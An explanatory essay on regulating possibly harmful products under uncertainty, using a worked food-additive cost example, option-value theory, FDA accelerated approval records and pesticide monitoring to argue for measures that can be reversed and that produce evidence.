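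California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws give officials information that they previously had to request. But a developer can report only the incidents it notices and recognises, just as a doctor can report a side effect only after suspecting the drug. An empty incident register would therefore be weak evidence of safety until someone had tested how many incidents developers miss.

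## Choosing measures that can be reversed and that produce evidence

Officials can decide now whether to restrict a product, order a study, and decide again when they have the result. A study is worth its cost if the result might change the decision and the better decision would save enough.

### What a study of the additive is worth

Monitoring has found no harm from the food additive in ten years, but it may be unable to detect the harm. Given that record, the additive has a 5.3 per cent chance (5.26 before rounding) of doing $200 million of damage a year. The restriction would cost $5 million a year and would cut any such damage to $40 million a year. Suppose the official plans for the next ten years and counts a dollar in the tenth year the same as a dollar today.

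Doing nothing for ten years carries a 5.26 per cent chance of $2 billion of damage, which is $105 million on average. Restricting the additive for all ten years costs $50 million and leaves a 5.26 per cent chance of $400 million of damage, which is $21 million on average, for a total of $71 million.

Now suppose scientists could run a one-year study for $1 million. If the additive is harmful, the study has a 0.9 probability of detecting it, and it never raises a false alarm. The additive stays on sale meanwhile, and the official restricts it only if the study finds harm. The expected cost has four parts:

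- The study costs $1 million.
- Expected damage during the first year is 5.26 per cent of $200 million, or $10.5 million.
- There is a 4.74 per cent chance that the additive is harmful and the study detects it. Nine years of restriction then cost $45 million and leave $360 million of damage. Together that is $405 million, or $19.2 million on average.
- There is a 0.53 per cent chance that the additive is harmful and the study misses it. Nine years of damage come to $1.8 billion, or $9.5 million on average.

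These add up to $40 million. If the official also restricts the additive during the study, the first year costs $7.1 million ($5 million for the restriction and $2.1 million in expected damage) instead of $10.5 million, and the total falls to $37 million.

| Plan | Expected cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $105 million |
| Restrict for ten years | $71 million |
| Study for a year, then restrict only if it finds harm | $40 million |
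| Restrict during the study, then lift unless it finds harm | $37 million |

The official should therefore be willing to pay up to about $35 million for the study, which costs $1 million. Most of the saving comes from the 95 per cent chance that the additive is harmless, in which case the official can stop paying for the restriction after one year.

A study with a detection probability below about 0.42 would save nothing. Even if it found no harm, the probability of harm would still be above the 3.1 per cent at which the restriction pays for itself, so the official would restrict the additive anyway. The study also has to use a different method from the existing monitoring, because an eleventh year of that monitoring would miss the same harms.

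A slower study can still be worthwhile. If it took five years and cost $1 million a year, with the restriction in force throughout, the ten-year total would be $56 million, well below $71 million.

### Restrictions that remove the evidence

The plan costs $37 million only if the study works equally well while the restriction is in force, which may not be true if the study relies on new cases. Suppose the restriction prevents 80 per cent of cases, and each case has an independent chance of revealing the harm. A study that would miss the harm with probability 0.1 at full sales would then miss it with probability 0.1 to the power 0.2, or 0.63. Its probability of detecting the harm would fall from 0.9 to 0.37, which is too low to change the decision. The official would keep the restriction anyway and spend $72 million, including the study, compared with $40 million if the additive stayed on sale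 during the study.

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying people who have already eaten the additive, since a restriction does not change what they ate. In 1953 officials could have withdrawn DES from pregnant women and still traced the thousands of children exposed before then. Past consumers are less useful for studying a harm that appears within hours and leaves no trace. In that case, officials could restrict the additive in only half the country. On the same assumptions, the detection probability would be 0.75 and the total cost about $50 million. That is more than the cost of leaving the additive on sale everywhere for a year, but it does not account for the benefit of comparing the two halves. People in the unrestricted half would also bear a risk partly for everyone else's benefit, and officials ought to tell them so.

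The $37 million plan also depends on the official lifting the restriction after a clean result. According to the OECD's summary, critics of the European Commission's guidance on precaution say that it wrongly treats such reversals as easy, because a restriction can leave a product with a lasting stigma. If the chance that the restriction would outlast a clean study is above about 10 per cent, leaving the additive on sale until the result arrives is cheaper. But officials may also fail to act on a bad result, especially if the manufacturer contests it. If there is a 5 per cent chance of that, the 10 per cent threshold rises to about 19 per cent.

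### The value of keeping a choice open

Some decisions cannot be undone at any price. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis makes such decisions look better than they are. Henry's example was a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests.

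Suppose that clearing a forest now would earn $10 million this decade and $60 million afterwards. If the forest is left standing, it earns nothing this decade and is then worth either $100 million or $10 million, with equal probability, depending on whether scientists find useful species in it. An owner who compares the $55 million average with the $70 million from clearing now would clear the forest. But an owner who waits a decade can keep the forest if it proves valuable and otherwise clear it for $60 million. Waiting is therefore worth $80 million on average, $10 million more than clearing now.

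An owner who waited but learned nothing would clear the forest a decade late and earn $60 million. Learning raises this to $80 million. The $20 million difference is the option value, and in this case it is larger than the $10 million the owner gives up by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes option value as the value of information to someone who has not yet taken the irreversible step. It is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher also shows that it is equivalent to the value to a company of being able to postpone building a factory. He admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had simply used averages in their calculations.

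Option value can favour delaying either controls or the activity they would restrict. Postponing controls on greenhouse gases keeps open the option of not spending money that can't be recovered, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out, but it also allows irreversible warming. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, 158 people were asked what they would pay for better water now or after another year of learning about the benefits. They wanted compensation for committing early equal to more than 75 per cent of the total they would pay. If waiting would not reduce the uncertainty, there is no reason to delay.

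Few studies have measured option value. One, on tropical forests in Costa Rica, found that option value justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than valuing the forest's ordinary benefits correctly. An official with a limited budget should probably improve the basic estimates of damage and cost first.

Most decisions about products can be reversed, but at a cost. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, changed the forest example so that clearing or keeping very large areas becomes gradually more expensive, with no absolute limit. The prospect of learning then doesn't always favour clearing less now, because the result depends on how the costs rise. Option value is therefore a strong argument against releasing a chemical that nobody can recover from rivers, but a much weaker one against selling a food additive that shops can remove within weeks.

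### When expected learning justifies less prevention

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) identifies the exact conditions under which the likelihood that science will improve should make society more careful in the meantime.

In their model, people consume c₁ of a good now and c₂ later. The good may be toxic, and each unit does an unknown amount of damage, x. A fraction δ of what people consume now is still toxic in the second period. Their later welfare is v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)), where v is the value they place on what remains after the damage. Researchers learn more about x between the two periods. The question is whether expecting better research should make people consume less now.

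Better research lets people adjust their later consumption to the true danger, which makes them better off on average and so gives them less reason to sacrifice today. But it also makes their later consumption depend on what researchers find, so their future welfare is less predictable. People who save more when the future is less certain will then want to consume less now.

Two properties of v determine which effect is stronger. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly risk makes them save. Expected learning justifies more prevention now only if P is at least 2A.

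Economists often assume that people's aversion to risking a given share of their wealth is the same however rich they are. If γ measures that aversion and w is wealth, then absolute risk aversion is A = γ/w and absolute prudence is P = (γ + 1)/w. The condition P ≥ 2A therefore holds only when γ is at most 1. Better research justifies more prevention now if γ is below 1, less if γ is above 1, and makes no difference if γ is exactly 1.

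Someone with a γ of 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved their spending for the rest of their life. Most people would probably refuse the toss, which implies a γ above 1. The 1/c formula for catastrophic losses has a γ of 2. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not settle the matter, but the condition looks demanding.

P ≥ 2A guarantees more prevention if the risk is small, if the damage can take only two values, or if v belongs to a standard family that includes the constant-γ case. Gollier and colleagues prove that for any v outside that family, even if P ≥ 2A, better research justifies more prevention for some risks and less for others.

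They then add irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, which strengthens the case for prevention if P is at least 2A. In one simulation where γ is 0.5, people start with a 50 per cent chance of high damage, and research will revise that chance to either 70 or 30 per cent. When people expect this research, they cut present consumption from 10 units to 4, or to less than 2 if the stock is irreversible. When γ is 2, the two effects conflict, and better research can lower or raise present consumption. The economist Charles Kolstad instead assumed that society cannot undo its pollution controls, which produced the opposite kind of irreversibility effect and made early precaution a mistake in his model.

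Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to keep more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis". That is a fair judgement of the advice as a general rule, but it does not weaken the case for the additive study, because a national loss of $200 million a year is small enough for risk aversion to matter little. Restricting the additive during the first year saves an average of $3.4 million whether or not anyone runs a study. If the additive built up in soil and officials might later want to remove it, the prospect of a study would be a further reason to restrict it now.

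### Drugs approved before the proof arrives

Since 1992, the FDA has provisionally approved some drugs for serious illnesses on early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumours. Under this system, called accelerated approval, the company must then run a trial to confirm that patients are better off. The main uncertainty is about benefit rather than hidden harm, but the system shows what happens when officials allow a product before the confirming evidence is in.

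In *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, Du, Zhang and Yang (2026) examined 161 US approvals of cancer drugs based on trials without a comparison group. By August 2025, companies had confirmed the benefit for 71 of these approvals, while 23 had been withdrawn and 67 were still unconfirmed. China, which began granting them later, had 105 such approvals, of which 78 were still unconfirmed and two had been withdrawn.

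The arrangement has produced evidence, since 94 of the American approvals reached a result, but the delays are harder to defend. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed all 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021 and found that 104 had unfinished trials. Of these, 35 had missed their original completion date, four of them by 5 to almost 12 years. From 2018 to 2021, the government's Medicare and Medicaid programmes spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials. One was Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, whose trial was 64 months late, according to Medical Economics. Completed trials took 48 months on average.

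Regulators should treat a late confirmatory trial as weak evidence that a drug does not have a high benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials of cancer drugs took a median of 2.3 years when they showed a high benefit and 3.9 years when they did not. Only a quarter of the high-benefit trials took longer than 3.4 years, compared with more than half of the others. If a trial is still running after 3.4 years, the odds that it will show a high benefit should fall by at least half. This holds whether companies hurried the promising trials or large benefits are simply quicker to demonstrate.

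Provisional approval can also tempt officials to accept weaker evidence at the start. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 drugs and raised concerns about three, which the FDA had approved despite the doubts of its own reviewers or advisers. Two of the three are now off the market. Withdrawal can be slow even when a trial fails, a complaint that *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* also records. If officials can legally reverse an approval but seldom do so promptly, patients get less protection than the approval's conditions suggest.

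### Follow-up studies that could find very little

The FDA can also order safety studies of drugs that have full approval. In its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, it distinguishes these requirements from commitments, which are studies that companies agree to in writing but are not legally required to conduct. A company has to report its progress every year until the FDA decides that the company has met the obligation or that the study is no longer feasible or useful.

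The share of postmarketing requirements on schedule is a poor measure of what regulators have learned, because a study with a distant deadline can be on schedule for years without producing any findings. RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* reports that 70 per cent of all open requirements were on schedule. Of the 316 requirements that the FDA set in the 2018 financial year, however, companies had completed 35 per cent by 2024, and another 24 per cent were behind schedule.

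South Korea had a stricter rule, which from 1995 required companies to follow a fixed number of patients, usually 600 or 3,000, after a new drug went on sale. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* (Wolter, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 studies that Pfizer ran under this rule from 2000 to 2024. The studies enrolled 21,179 people and produced no significant new safety information. Wolter and colleagues, who were employed by Pfizer, regard their results as support for Korea's decision to abolish the requirement in February 2025.

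These studies were of little use, but that does not show that the drugs had no hidden harms. If none of 600 patients has a particular reaction, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 200. Fourteen of the 24 studies missed their enrolment target, and those 14 enrolled on average only a third of the planned number. One cancer study reached 4 per cent of its target of 3,000, or about 120 people, so it could have missed even a reaction that affects 1 patient in 40. None of the studies had a comparison group, which made them especially poor at detecting extra cases of heart attack or other common illnesses. Officials had set the number of patients according to the drug's approval status and its use abroad, without calculating what harm that number could reveal.

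Under the new system, companies can propose a number for each study that takes account of how common the disease is. This should make studies easier to finish, but it will make them more informative only if regulators also ask how likely each study is to detect the harm.

Searching existing health records avoids having to recruit patients. Such searches raise many false alarms, so an alarm like the one European records could have given about rofecoxib would not by itself justify withdrawing the drug, but it would be a good reason to start a careful study immediately. Searches also remain possible after a restriction, since the records of past patients still exist. They work for medicines because doctors record who took what and when. Nobody keeps such records for food additives, and the records for pesticides are not much better.

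### Monitoring pesticides as regulators monitor medicines

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers began using in the 1990s, often as a seed coating. In 2013 the European Union banned the use of three of them on crops that attract bees, and in 2018 it extended the ban to all outdoor use. The 2013 ban left some fields treated and others untreated, so researchers could still study exposure under ordinary farming. The wider ban gave bees more protection but removed most of the exposure they could have studied.

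Neonicotinoid insecticides had passed the tests for approval, but such tests use only a few species under controlled conditions. *Postregistration monitoring of pesticides is urgently required to protect ecosystems* (2017) argues that neonicotinoids, like DDT before them, affected many more parts of the ecosystem than the risk assessments had suggested.

*Toward pesticidovigilance* (Milner and Boyd, 2017), written while Boyd was chief scientific adviser to the British environment department, traces the problem to weak monitoring after approval. Regulators treat pesticides much like medicines until approval. After that, drug regulators collect reports of side effects for as long as a medicine is on sale, but a pesticide is typically licensed for 10 to 15 years with no comparable monitoring of its environmental effects. Britain had one of the most developed systems in the world and investigated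 reported incidents, but it did not systematically measure pesticide residues in the environment, and nobody had estimated how many incidents went unreported.

Regulators also approve each use of a pesticide without limiting the total. The amount of neonicotinoids applied across the British landscape roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2014, and farmers could have followed every label while this happened. Without measurements of residues before and after 2013, it is hard to tell how much the European restrictions reduced exposure, let alone whether they caused any change in bee numbers.

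Milner and Boyd propose that manufacturers and growers monitor where pesticides go and what effects they have, using a data-collection method registered in advance. Regulators could then relax or tighten the rules as knowledge improved. Where a crop is vital, regulators might permit some chemicals that are now banned. Milner and Boyd also warn that withdrawing a pesticide abruptly can push farmers towards substitutes that are just as harmful.

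Registering the method in advance is the best part of the proposal, because it prevents a company from choosing what to measure after seeing the results. Copying the system for reporting drug side effects would be less helpful. Doctors fail to report most reactions even in patients they examine, and a beekeeper who finds a dead colony has much less chance of identifying the cause. If someone independent regularly sampled soil, water and insects, officials could measure how likely the sampling was to detect a harm.

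Another way to learn safely is to introduce a product gradually. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* describes a hypothetical regulator deciding whether to allow the first steam engines, and suggests small pilots and periodic reviews instead of a single yes-or-no decision. Such pilots are good at revealing dangers like exploding boilers, but they could not have revealed global warming, which depended on millions of engines. A pesticide trial on ten farms could likewise miss harms that appear only with widespread use. Monitoring therefore needs to continue as use grows.

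### Setting the terms of review in advance

A provisional restriction is more likely to end at the right time if officials say beforehand what would end it. They can calculate this for the additive. Its odds of being harmful are 1 to 18, and the restriction stops being worthwhile when they fall below 1 to 31. Silence therefore has to multiply the odds by 0.58 or less. If d is the chance that new monitoring would detect the harm in any one year, b is the chance that it has a blind spot and could never detect it, and n is the number of silent years, the official can lift the restriction when:

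b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ ≤ 0.58

The table shows how many years of silence that takes.

| Chance of detection each year | No blind spot | 30% chance of a blind spot | 60% chance of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 years | 18 years | Never |
| 0.1 | 6 years | 9 years | Never |
| 0.2 | 3 years | 5 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 2 years | Never |

A review date is of little use without a required probability of detecting the harm. Three years without a detected case would justify lifting the restriction if monitoring had a 0.2 chance of detecting the harm each year and no blind spot, but not if the chance were 0.1. Officials should measure that chance while the restriction is in force, because lower sales leave fewer cases to detect.

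The years should count only once the harm has had time to appear, unless researchers can find an early sign of the disease to base the rule on.

The same approach works for tightening a restriction. Suppose withdrawing the additive would cost $20 million a year and prevent all the damage. That is $15 million more than the restriction costs, and it would prevent a further $40 million of damage if the additive is harmful, so withdrawal is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 37.5 per cent. Starting from odds of 1 to 18, a finding would justify withdrawal only if it were at least about 11 times as likely with a harmful additive as with a harmless one. A positive result from a study that detects 90 per cent of harmful additives and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones is 18 times as likely, and would raise the probability of harm to 50 per cent. If false alarms were twice as common,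 the same result would raise it to only 33 per cent, which would justify keeping the restriction but not withdrawing the additive.

Officials also have to decide in advance what happens if the evidence does not arrive. Under accelerated approval, a drug usually stays on sale while its trial is late, so patients and public insurers bear much of the burden of the delay. An approval that expired on a fixed date unless the company delivered its results would shift that burden to the company. It could also deprive patients of a good drug because its trial was slow, so the regulator would need the power to extend the deadline for delays outside the company's control.

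For the additive, the published rule could end the restriction after five consecutive years without a detected harm, as long as an independent test each year shows a detection probability of at least 0.2 and the chance of a blind spot is no more than 30 per cent. A year in which the monitoring fails that test would not count. The manufacturer could shorten the restriction by paying for better monitoring. With a detection probability of 0.5, two years would be enough.
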